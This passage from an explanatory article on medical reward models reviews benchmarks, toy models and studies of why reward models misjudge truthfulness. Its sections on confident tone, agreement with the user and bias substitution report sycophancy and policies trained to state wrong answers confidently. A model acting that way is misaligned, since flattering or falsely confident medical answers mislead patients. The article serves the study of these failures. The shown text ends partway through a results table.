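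The scores by error type are similarly low. Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 has a PRMScore of 55.0% on chains with an inserted distraction, 53.8% on chains that consider too few diagnoses and 53.2% on chains that wrongly dismiss alternatives. GPT-5.4 scores 79.6% on chains that wrongly dismiss alternatives, its best result for any type. On chains with a replaced medical fact, Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 scores 58.5% and GPT-5.4 scores 75.9%. Each score covers every step in the chain, and one chain can contain several types of error, so these figures don't isolate a model's ability to spot one type.

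Process reward models trained on mathematics mostly missed the medical errors. Among those that passed a check of the test setup, the best flagged 31.7% of faulty steps. Its PRMScore of 62.7% was higher than that of Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, probably because the math model rejected fewer correct steps. A developer who cared most about catching dangerous errors would still prefer the medical model.

The Qwen3-8B model that Zheng and colleagues trained has by far the best PRMScore in the table, but it was trained on 6,870 other questions with errors planted in the same way. In a separate analysis of the steps where each error type occurs, it caught 97.5% of altered numbers, which would presumably include a changed dose, but only 67.2% of replaced medical facts, 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites.

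### From planted errors to natural ones

Zheng and colleagues also tested their trained process reward model on natural errors. Three language models each wrote 64 solutions to every question in MedQA (1,273 questions) and MedMCQA (4,183 questions). The reward model scored each solution by its weakest step, and the researchers took the answer from the highest-scoring solution.

| Model writing the answers | MedQA, majority vote | MedQA, highest scorer | MedMCQA, majority vote | MedMCQA, highest scorer |
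|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.1% | 73.1% | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| Meerkat-8B | 75.8% | 70.1% | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 78.0% | 78.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Choosing the solution that the reward model scored highest was less accurate than majority voting in five of six cases, by as much as 5.7 points, even though the model accepts 95% of correct steps and catches three-quarters of planted errors. Majority voting is a strong baseline, so the scores may still be better than chance. Some of the rejected solutions may also have reached the right option through a faulty step, in which case the low score was correct.

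The scores were more useful when the researchers combined them with voting. They added up the scores of all solutions that chose the same option and picked the option with the highest total. This beat the plain vote in all six cases, by 0.24 to 1.10 points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

One likely reason for the difference is that a single badly overrated solution wins when only the highest of 64 scores counts, whereas in a weighted vote it adds at most one vote's worth of score to the wrong option.

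### The medical tests compared

| Test | What it measured | Answers | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrow and colleagues, rubric scores | Whether the correct answer scored higher | Correct and false answers to 195 questions | Planted errors | Paired AUROC 0.79 (chance 0.50); no scalar reward model |
| UltraMedical, picking exam answers | Whether the pick had the right option | Sampled answers with natural errors | Exam answer keys | General reward model 62.9%, greedy decoding 68.6% (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) |
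| UltraMedical, preference benchmark | Agreement with checked preferences | 777 pairs written by language models | GPT-4, corrected by three biomedical researchers | General scalar models 75–76%, medical model 80.5% (chance 50%) |
| Med-RewardBench, accuracy criterion | Which answer doctors thought more accurate | Pairs of answers about medical images | Three general practitioners | Typical prompted model about 55% (chance 50%) |
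| MedPRMBench, faulty steps | Whether each reasoning step was sound | Reasoning chains with planted errors | Records of the planted errors, reviewed by 86 doctors | Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 flagged 83.8% of faulty steps and accepted 39.9% of correct ones |
| MedPRMBench, picking exam answers | Whether the pick had the right option | 64 sampled solutions per question, natural errors | Exam answer keys | Trained process reward model below majority vote in five of six cases |

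## Why a reward model can score at or below chance

UltraMedical's general reward model may have chosen correct exam answers less often than a random draw would have. An accuracy near 50% on truthful–untruthful pairs can mean that the scores carry no information about truth. A reward model that has learned nothing about methotrexate will rank the weekly and daily answers by other differences between them, and if those differences favour neither answer, it will be right about half the time. An accuracy near 50% can also mean that the scores contain information about truth but something else cancels its effect.

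A reward model whose scores are unrelated to truthfulness will have an accuracy of about 50%. If accuracy is reliably below 50% and the labels are right, the model must be favoring some property that is more common in the untruthful answers, such as greater length or a confident tone.

### A toy model

Suppose that being true adds 0.5 to the truthful answer's lead over the untruthful one, and that each extra 100 words adds 0.4. Other features of the answers also affect the scores, and these vary from pair to pair. If their combined effect follows a standard logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the share of pairs that the truthful answer wins is

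P(truthful answer scores higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.5 + 0.4w)))

where w is the truthful answer's extra length in hundreds of words, and is negative if that answer is shorter. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but it describes how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, not how often a rater prefers an answer. The last column of the table shows a reward model with the same taste for length and no knowledge of the truth:

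| Length of the truthful answer | Truth adds 0.5 | Truth adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words longer | 75% | 65% |
| Equal | 62% | 50% |
| 125 words shorter | 50% | 38% |
| 150 words shorter | 48% | 35% |
| 300 words shorter | 33% | 23% |

The same reward model could therefore get 62%, 48% or 33% on three test sets that differ only in the lengths of their answers. When the truthful answer is 125 words shorter than the untruthful one, the model's accuracy is exactly 50%, even though truth still raises the score. The model whose score doesn't depend on truth also gets 50%, but on pairs of equal length.

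Reversing the ranking would raise accuracy from 33% to 67% only on test sets like this one. On pairs of equal length, the reversed ranking would be right 38% of the time.

Balancing the lengths of the answers only partly removes the effect of length. If the truthful answer is 300 words shorter in half of the pairs and 300 words longer in the other half, the accuracies are 33% and 85%, respectively. Their average is 59%, slightly below the 62% for pairs of equal length.

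### Missing medical knowledge

A reward model might rank a pair wrongly because it hasn't learned the relevant fact, or because it has learned the fact but gives it too little weight. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tried to separate these explanations on general questions. They trained reward models on one kind of question and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. To estimate what a model was capable of, they also trained it on up to 650 examples of the kind it would be tested on.

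With that extra training, the main model, LLaMA-30B, scored close to 100% on most of the tests. These scores had almost no correlation (below 0.07) with its scores without the extra examples, so lack of knowledge explained few of its failures. In most cases, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples of the target kind completely changed the results. Six examples can hardly teach a model a subject, but they can show it which existing knowledge to use.

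Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may have taught the model some new facts or quirks of the test set. Their questions also covered subjects that language models have learned a lot about, such as cooking and American history. Gaps in a model's knowledge are more likely to matter for an unusual drug interaction. In the MedHallu study, for instance, the detectors did much better when given the relevant abstract.

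### Length, structure, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery of the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase it. Rewriting also introduces other changes, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each altered answer back to its original form, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair.

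The four reward models tested favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They disagreed least about lists (about 15% of pairs), because people liked lists too.

All four reward models learned from the same preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, raters picked the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify such imbalances. However, the models' 89.5% preference for lists doesn't mean that a list adds much to the score. When two answers differ only in layout, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to decide the ranking every time. The experiment shows that the bonus exists, but not whether it is large enough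 to outweigh the penalty for a wrong dose.

The rewrites also changed some facts. In one printed example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became a longer one that specifies at least 30 minutes of daily activity and mentions the hormone cortisol. A model that scored this version higher might have been responding to the added information.

Preferring vague answers can even raise measured truthfulness, because an answer that makes no specific claims, such as the true but vague "Exercise supports health", has few chances to be wrong. A reward model that favours vague answers will do well on tests where the truthful answers are the vaguer ones, and badly on tests where the truthful answers specify a drug and a dose.

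Length doesn't always raise the score either. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same language model then padded the correct solution. On average, the incorrect solutions had 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the padded correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, where chance is 50%:

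| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Padding raised the older DeBERTa model's accuracy and lowered that of the four newer models. Under the toy model, the DeBERTa figures imply that each extra 100 words adds about 0.54 to the score, while being correct adds only about 0.05. For the AllenAI model, each extra 100 words subtracts about 0.40 and being correct adds about 1.4. The DeBERTa model's 83.7% accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from length. The AllenAI model can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the padding cancels most of that advantage, leaving its accuracy at 56.2%.

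Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrected because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Alternatively, a small language model may add mistakes or waffle when it pads a solution, in which case a lower score is fair. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. The newer models therefore don't always penalise length, and a developer can't assume whether they will favour or penalise longer medical answers. Clinicians preferred longer answers on MOOVE, which suggests that training on their labels would make a reward model favour length.

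### Confident tone

Truthful medical answers sometimes have to express doubt, which can lower their scores. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four general test sets, and compared them with incorrect answers stated plainly. Accuracy was below 50% in 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, accuracy ranged from 30.9% to 56.8%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, got 46.3%.

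Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 19 of the 20 combinations, when both answers were wrong, the plainly stated one usually scored higher than the hedged one. A policy trained on such scores would learn to state wrong answers confidently.

The phrase in the experiment expresses the writer's own doubt, and many readers would reasonably prefer an answer without it. "Trials disagree about whether this treatment works" is instead a claim about the evidence, which can be true or false. Reward models may penalise this kind of caution less.

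### Agreement with the user

A patient who asks about methotrexate may add that they think the tablets are for daily use. An answer that agrees would be dangerous to follow, even though it is pleasant to read. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared answers that correct a user's mistaken belief with convincingly written answers that agree with it. Both people and reward models preferred the agreeing answer in a "non-negligible fraction" of cases.

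Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 for best-of-N selection. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers more often repeated users' mistakes or tailored feedback to users' opinions. Selection with a less sycophantic reward model consistently gave fewer sycophantic answers, so selection alone does not explain the sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward model scores change when the user suggests an answer in a single sentence. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so baseline accuracy was 100%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The rates were highest for the DeBERTa model (63.3%) and the AllenAI model (58.3%), so their pairwise accuracy fell to at most 37% and 42%.

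Agreeing with the user also has benefits. When the user suggested the correct answer to MMLU questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong on its own, the model gave that answer the highest score 82.6% of the time. Agreeing is a good rule if users are usually right, so it will probably do less harm with questions from pharmacists than from patients who have heard a rumour.

Raters may teach a reward model to favor agreement even if they don't want flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of preference data and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model could learn from such cases to favor agreement even when a patient is wrong.

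### Common misconceptions

A false answer can also score well because many people believe it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) describes "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a language model is likely to give because of its training text. One of the paper's questions is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help.

In the multiple-choice version of the test, Lin and colleagues calculated the probability each language model assigned to the true and false answers. Most models scored below chance, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. One would expect this if the falsehoods come from imitation, because a larger model imitates its training text better.

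The choice of questions also lowered the scores. The 817 questions include 437 that remained after Lin and colleagues removed ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Scores below chance on these questions therefore don't show that language models get most health questions wrong. The models tested date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

Developers build reward models from language models, so a reward model might inherit the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for in language models. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models they had trained on ordinary instructions and academic questions still favoured answers that imitated human misconceptions. Their tests included TruthfulQA.

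The LLaMA-30B reward model agreed on 70% of test examples with a simple rule that picks the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text the original language model predicts better. It picked the correct answer on only 66%. Text about tablets says "once a day" far more often than "once a week", so a model that favored familiar wording could easily score the incorrect daily dose of methotrexate above the correct weekly dose.

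It's less clear that reward models learn perplexity itself as a shortcut. If they did, they should rely on it more after training on data where the shortcut works well, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of 0.2). They suggest that models may give more weight to features that are common in their pretraining text. Larger reward models did not do better on the tests designed to expose such failures. Even the best of the seven training methods scored near or below chance on six of the final benchmark's 15 tests, although the researchers picked those 15 partly because models did poorly on them.

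### How medical preference training can teach style

Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine, but *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar et al., 2026) found a similar problem in language models that answer questions about medical images. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable it makes an answer than a frozen earlier copy does.

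Developers often avoid paying for expert labels by using a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured. As training on these pairs continued, the implicit reward ranked more of them correctly and the policy's answers approached the length of the references, but the policy's answers did not become more medically accurate.

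A reward model that favors short answers can have high pairwise accuracy without having learned medicine, if the preferred answers are both medically correct and shorter. The same model might well score below chance on a test set where the true answers are long and the false ones short.

To fix this, the researchers took the policy's own answer and changed only the clinically decisive words, such as "left" to "right" in a description of a lung. Their method, FIRE-MPO, rewards only the words that differ. They compared three trained models on the same chest X-ray reports and recorded which gave the most reward to the medical words. On correct reports, the model trained with DPO gave the most in 14% of cases, the one trained with MMedPO in 27% and the one trained with FIRE-MPO in 59%. Three equally good methods would each do so about a third of the time. These percentages show how often each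 model came first, not how much of its reward went to medical words.

DPO can still improve medical accuracy. In the study's main comparison, it raised one model's accuracy on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, from 70.3% to 79.4% on the SLAKE image test, but another model's accuracy on the open questions fell from 56.2% to 50.8%.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

A developer who finds an accuracy of 48% can change one thing at a time and score the answers again:

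| Test | Change | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Match length | Keep only pairs of similar length | Accuracy rises above 50%: length was hiding knowledge |
| Rewrite style | Give the same facts in another layout or tone | Scores change although the facts haven't |
| Supply evidence | Add the official advice to the question | Accuracy rises: the reward model lacked the fact |
| Reverse the user's belief | Have the user suggest "weekly", then "daily" | The ranking follows the user |

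Matching answers by length can discard most of a test set. Fitting the toy model's formula to the results from all pairs avoids this and still gives an estimate of accuracy at equal length. Trimming the longer answers is riskier because it can change their medical content, for example by removing the warning signs from an answer about methotrexate.

Style rewrites need to be checked for factual changes, since even the exercise example gained new claims. Rewriting both answers in a pair keeps the rewriter's style from favouring one answer. The most informative comparison includes each answer in every style, as RM-Bench does.

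A reward model may lack the fact even if supplying evidence doesn't help, because it may never have learned to use supplied text. If evidence does help, a further check is to supply a leaflet with the false instruction "once a day". If the reward model then scores the once-a-day answer higher, it is measuring faithfulness to the leaflet rather than truthfulness.

A test for the effect of the user's belief should keep the two answers the same and change the belief stated in the question. Suppose truth adds 0.5 to an answer's score, as before, and agreement with the user adds 1. If the answers are equally long, accuracy is 82% when the user is right and 38% when the user is wrong. Accuracy would be 62% on a test set in which users never state a belief, so the effect of agreement would go undetected.

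### Whether removing one bias strengthens another

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. For length, they averaged a model's internal representations of padded solutions and of concise ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "length direction". They then removed this direction from the representations before the final layer computed the score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had no way to recognise a correct solution other than its preference for length.

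The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging, but it also made the model more likely to score unnecessarily hedged answers above plain correct ones. On MMLU, the share of cases in which the Skywork-V2 Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one rose from 46.3% to 73.0%. But on questions the model already ranked correctly, the share in which it scored a plain correct answer above the same answer with a hedge fell from 99.7% to 65.4%.

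Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On mathematics questions, the edit raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. It also lowered the model's agreement with correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% when the model had been wrong on its own.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give an example of one bias replacing another during training. They trained a small Llama model on scores from the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty was responsible.

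Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to pressure moving from length to confidence. Much of it may happen simply because hedges and explanations take up words, so a policy that has to be brief will drop them. In either case, a developer who penalised length in a medical model could end up with brief, confident and less accurate advice.

There is a proof that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because training changes which answers the policy writes, and the new bias may appear only in the new answers. In a survey of 30 published works on reducing bias, none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

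Removing one bias can sometimes leave others no worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs that marked the longer, vaguer or otherwise altered answer as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall RewardBench performance was maintained. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) corrected several biases at once in five reward models, choosing the corrections to suit each dataset. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of human votes where style conflicted with the preferred answer, it rose from about 33% to 51%, though those votes record preference, not truth.

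Answers selected by one of the edited reward models, and policies trained with it, also became less wordy and less sycophantic, and a language model rated their quality about the same. That evaluation did not rate confidence, so it could have missed a rise in unjustified confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together, on answers selected by the corrected reward model or written by a policy trained with it. For a medical reward model, someone who can check the facts therefore has to label those new answers as well as the original test set.

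## Training reward models for medical correctness

Correcting a trained reward model's biases one at a time is difficult, so some developers change the labels by asking raters which answer is more correct, or whether an answer is correct, rather than which one they prefer. The training loss can stay the same. If a pharmacist marks the weekly methotrexate answer as more correct than the daily one, the Bradley–Terry loss raises its score as it would for a preference.

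Correctness labels differ most from general preference labels when two answers are equally correct, because a rater asked about correctness can mark a tie instead of picking the answer with the tidier layout. Layout can still affect the reward model's scores if the more correct answers in the training pairs also tend to be tidier.

### What better pairwise accuracy is worth

Pairwise accuracy doesn't directly tell a developer how many more patients will see a truthful answer. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are truthful, the policy writes two answers to each question, and the system shows the one with the higher score. If the two answers are independent, both are truthful 36% of the time, both are untruthful 16% of the time, and there is one of each in the remaining 48%. The reward model can only make a difference in that 48%. With a pairwise accuracy of a, the chance that the chosen answer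 is truthful is 0.36 + 0.48a:

| Pairwise accuracy | Chosen answer is truthful |
|---|---|
| 40% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 69.6% |
| 100% | 84.0% |

When a reward model chooses between two answers, the patient is no better off than with a single answer if the model's accuracy is at chance, and worse off if it is 40%. Even a perfect reward model would select a true answer at most 84% of the time, because sometimes both answers are false.

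Real gains will usually be smaller, because a policy tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. If it answers half of the questions truthfully 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but only 30% of pairs contain one truthful and one untruthful answer. A pairwise accuracy of 70% then raises the share of truthful answers to 66% instead of 69.6%.

### Quark's correctness model

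*Quark Medical Alignment* describes a scalar reward model trained on correctness. Experts compare two answers to a medical question and mark one as more factually accurate or call a tie. To get more pairs, the developers use stronger language models to find logical flaws in answers and generate synthetic comparisons. They also record whether an answer is clearly or only slightly better, to make the reward model more sensitive to serious errors.

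The training objective adds the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for pairs with a winner to a separate loss, with an adjustable weight, for tied pairs, which make up as many as half of those the experts judged. The tie loss appears to contain a misprint. The paper gives it as −ln σ(|d|), where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference in scores. This is 0.69 when tied answers have equal scores and only 0.05 when they are 3 points apart. With a minus sign before |d|, the loss is still 0.69 for equal scores but rises to 3.05 for scores 3 points apart, which fits the aim of keeping tied scores close.

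The developers first continue pre-training the underlying language model on medical text, so that it has more of the knowledge needed to recognise errors. They then train the reward model on the large synthetic set, followed by the expert pairs. This order makes sense because the synthetic pairs are cheap to produce but may teach the model to spot artificial flaws, which the expert pairs can partly correct.

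The developers are also exploring a version that receives retrieved clinical guidelines along with the question and answer. Given the current methotrexate advice, a reward model would only have to detect that "once a day" contradicts it. Replacing an outdated guideline is also much easier than collecting new labels and retraining.

The paper reports that using ties improved accuracy at judging medical correctness by 1–2%, presumably percentage points. This gain comes from the tie loss, so it doesn't show how much better correctness labels are than preference labels, or how much the medical pre-training and guidelines contribute. In the best-of-two example with independent answers, a gain of 1–2 points in pairwise accuracy would raise the chance that the chosen answer is truthful by 0.5–1 points.

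The paper gives this figure without the starting accuracy or the number of test pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, although testing both versions on the same pairs would make the comparison more precise. The same passage doesn't specify whether the test used new questions, answers from new language models or experts who hadn't labelled the training pairs. The gain is plausible, but it's unclear how much of it would remain in other settings.

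### EVAL and upper gastrointestinal bleeding

*Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) labels each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. Giuffrè, You and colleagues worked with five senior clinical guideline authors to write 13 questions about bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Nine ask for specific advice, such as the haemoglobin level at which to give a transfusion, and four describe a patient and ask how to manage the case.

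Five setups of older language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote 7,150 answers to these questions at temperatures from 0 to 2 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Four medical experts graded the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. An answer passed only if it contained no inaccuracies, addressed the question and covered everything critical. A truthful answer that left out something critical therefore got the same label as a false one.

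The reward model has only 350 million parameters and learned to predict the probability that an answer would pass. When it gives an answer a 0.9 chance of passing, the loss is 0.11 if the answer passes and 2.30 if it fails. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these probabilities have a fixed meaning, so a developer could withhold every answer that scores below 0.5.

Giuffrè and colleagues tested the reward model on answers from two new setups, with 1,430 answers each. One was GPT-4 with guideline text in its prompt, and the other was GPT-4o fine-tuned on guidelines. The reward model's verdict matched the experts' grade for 87.9% of the GPT-4 answers and 81.8% of the GPT-4o ones. The researchers then had it choose the highest scorer out of five candidates, which they call rejection sampling although no training follows:

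| Temperature | GPT-4, no selection | GPT-4, best of five | GPT-4o, no selection | GPT-4o, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 51.0% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 79.6% |
| Above 1.6 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 4.2% | 9.3% |

The abstract reports an overall improvement of 8.36%, which is the relative gain for GPT-4o. However, the overall accuracies in the paper's table, 52.9% and 59.8%, imply a relative gain of 13%. Averaging over the 11 temperature settings gives about 67% without selection and 73% with it, a relative gain of about 8%, so the error is probably in the table's overall accuracies.

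Much of the improvement comes from temperatures too high for medical advice. Below 1.2, where both setups were already right almost nine times out of ten, selection added only one percentage point. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, almost every set of five answers would contain at least one accurate answer, and a good reward model would get close to 100%. So either the errors were concentrated in a few questions, or the reward model couldn't distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. With only 13 questions, one that GPT-4o always got wrong would account for 7.7 of the 10.7 points of error.

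The agreement rates look better because they pool answers from all questions and temperatures. A reward model can do well on such a pool by detecting garbled text and learning which questions are hard for language models. For GPT-4o answers below temperature 1.2, the reward model correctly classified 89.3% of the inaccurate answers but only 72.6% of the accurate ones. It therefore matched the experts on about 74% of these answers, while calling every answer accurate would have matched them on 89%.

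The two test setups were new to the reward model, but they used the same 13 questions it was trained on. The paper describes a single panel of four experts for all these answers. Giuffrè and colleagues also tested the reward model on 117 questions that trainee doctors had asked during simulated cases, and they acknowledge that a gap remained between its grading and human grading. They don't claim that it would work as well on entirely different clinical questions.

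### How Med-PRM labels and scores steps

EVAL judges each answer as a whole, while *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model to score each step of the reasoning. Most of the training questions came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. For each question, a language model wrote 16 step-by-step solutions, and a search system looked for relevant passages in clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references. Given the passages, the question, the correct answer and a solution, Gemini 2.0 Flash then marked each step right or wrong. The labels cost about $20 in total.

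An older automatic method scores each step of a solution by continuing from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This can penalise good steps. In one exam question, a woman with an overactive thyroid has double vision and eye pain. The first two steps of one solution summarised her symptoms correctly, but later steps attributed them to overactive nerves and led to the wrong option. Continuations from the early steps rarely reached the correct answer, so the older method gave those steps low scores. Gemini had a retrieved passage saying that double vision points to Graves' eye disease, which is autoimmune. Gemini accepted the two early steps and rejected the last two, as the medical experts did.

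A physician and two senior medical students checked 180 steps from six training questions. On the three harder questions, their judgements correlated at 0.71 with Gemini's labels, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two versions of the older method. This is good evidence that the labels improved, though six questions is a small sample. The check tested only the labels, not the reward model, which has to score steps without seeing the correct exam answer.

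The trained reward model receives the retrieved passages, the question and the solution, and estimates the probability that each step is correct. The lowest step score becomes the score of the whole solution. If eight steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the solution gets 0.05, while an average would give it 0.85 and hide the bad step. However, longer solutions are more likely to be marked down by mistake. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will give a low score to 14% of correct three-step solutions and 37% of correct nine-step ones.

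### What selection by step scores adds

Yun and colleagues had four language models write 64 solutions to each MedQA test question. The table compares the average solution with three ways of using all 64. In the weighted vote, each solution's score counts towards the option it chose:

| Model writing the solutions | Average solution | Majority vote | Highest scorer | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
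| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.8% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| The same model, trained on solutions Med-PRM selected | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.5% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 79.9% |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |

The largest gain is 13.7 points, for Meerkat-8B with the weighted vote, but an ordinary majority vote, which needs no reward model, accounts for 9.4 of those points. Across the four models, using the reward model to weight the vote added 3.4 to 4.3 points over a majority vote, and using it to pick the highest-scoring answer added 0.8 to 3.9. Process reward models trained with the older labelling method did worse than a majority vote when used to pick the highest-scoring answer, on average over all the benchmarks.

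Training a policy on the selected solutions slightly reduced the average solution's accuracy, from 68.8% to 67.2%, and improved the weighted vote by only one point. Med-PRM was therefore more useful for choosing among existing answers than for teaching the model to write better ones, at least with this training method.

The benefit also depended on the type of question. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, picking the highest-scoring one matched a majority vote on MedMCQA (63.4% for both), which Yun and colleagues describe as centred on knowledge, and did slightly worse on the medical part of MMLU (81.2% against 81.6%). On DDXPlus, which asks for a diagnosis based on a patient's symptoms and history, picking the highest-scoring solution beat the majority vote, 78.0% to 75.2%.

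The test questions were new, and the DDXPlus questions came from a source that wasn't used in training. The gains also appeared with UltraMedical and Meerkat, so they aren't limited to one answer-writing model. But the exam results were scored against answer keys, and no independent experts read the selected solutions.

### Right options and true explanations

As in PPE, a solution can match the answer key and still contain a falsehood. Scoring every step should help catch this, but exam accuracy can't show whether it does. Suppose selection raises the share of correct solutions from 75% to 80%. If a fifth of the correct solutions contain a falsehood both before and after selection, the share of all solutions that are correct and free of falsehoods rises from 60% to 64%. But if selection favours more elaborate explanations, and a quarter of the selected correct solutions contain a falsehood,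 that share stays at 60%.

Med-PRM's open-ended tests are a little closer to free text, because the language model has to name a diagnosis without a list of options. On cases based on reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a majority vote. On cases based on MedQA, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.2%. These percentages are consistent with sets of 120 and 214 cases, so the gains would be ten cases in the first set and three in the second.

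Gemini 2.0 Flash both labelled the training steps and graded the diagnoses. If it wrongly treats two diseases as the same, the reward model may learn the mistake, and Gemini will then grade it as correct. The grading also covered only whether the diagnosis was correct, so a false statement in the explanation wouldn't necessarily have counted against an answer.

EVAL's experts read whole answers, so its labels are more relevant to free text than an exam key, although it has few questions. The best medical test would combine the two designs, with many new questions and experts who check every claim in the selected answers.

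### Checking support before correctness

A reward model may treat agreement with a retrieved document as proof of truth. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "thinking-supervised reward model" meant to prevent this. For each sentence in an answer, the model first judges whether the supplied documents support the sentence, then writes out its reasoning, and finally judges whether the sentence is correct. If the document were the misprinted methotrexate label, the ideal output for "take one dose daily" would be "supported", then an explanation of why the label must be wrong, then "incorrect".

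The training data come from everyday questions typed into Tencent's Chinese search engine, so the results aren't medical findings. Annotators first labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported. A separate annotator then checked whether it was true, using web searches and reference works, and wrote a short reason. The reward model learned to reproduce the support label, the truth judgement and the reason. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct judgements, with an extra reward for catching false sentences because only about 13% of sentences were false.

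The test used 214 new queries with about four answers each. The full model had an F1 score of 0.345 for finding false sentences, compared with 0.319 for a reward model that judged sentences directly and 0.256 for one trained on whole answers. Flagging every sentence as false would score about 0.22. The full model also identified the worst answer to a query 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the model that judged sentences directly and roughly 25% for a random guess (or more if several answers tie for worst).

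Judging support first therefore seems to help, but only by two or three points, and these models still can't reliably find false sentences. The test queries were new, but they came from the same search engine as the training data, and the paper doesn't describe separate annotators for the test.

Ma and colleagues also used the reward model to train a policy. They tested it on 94 difficult search queries and on 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset, with GPT-4.1 as the judge of correctness:

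| Reward used in training | Search queries, fully correct answers | CRUD, fully correct answers | CRUD, correct sentences in the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 94 | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
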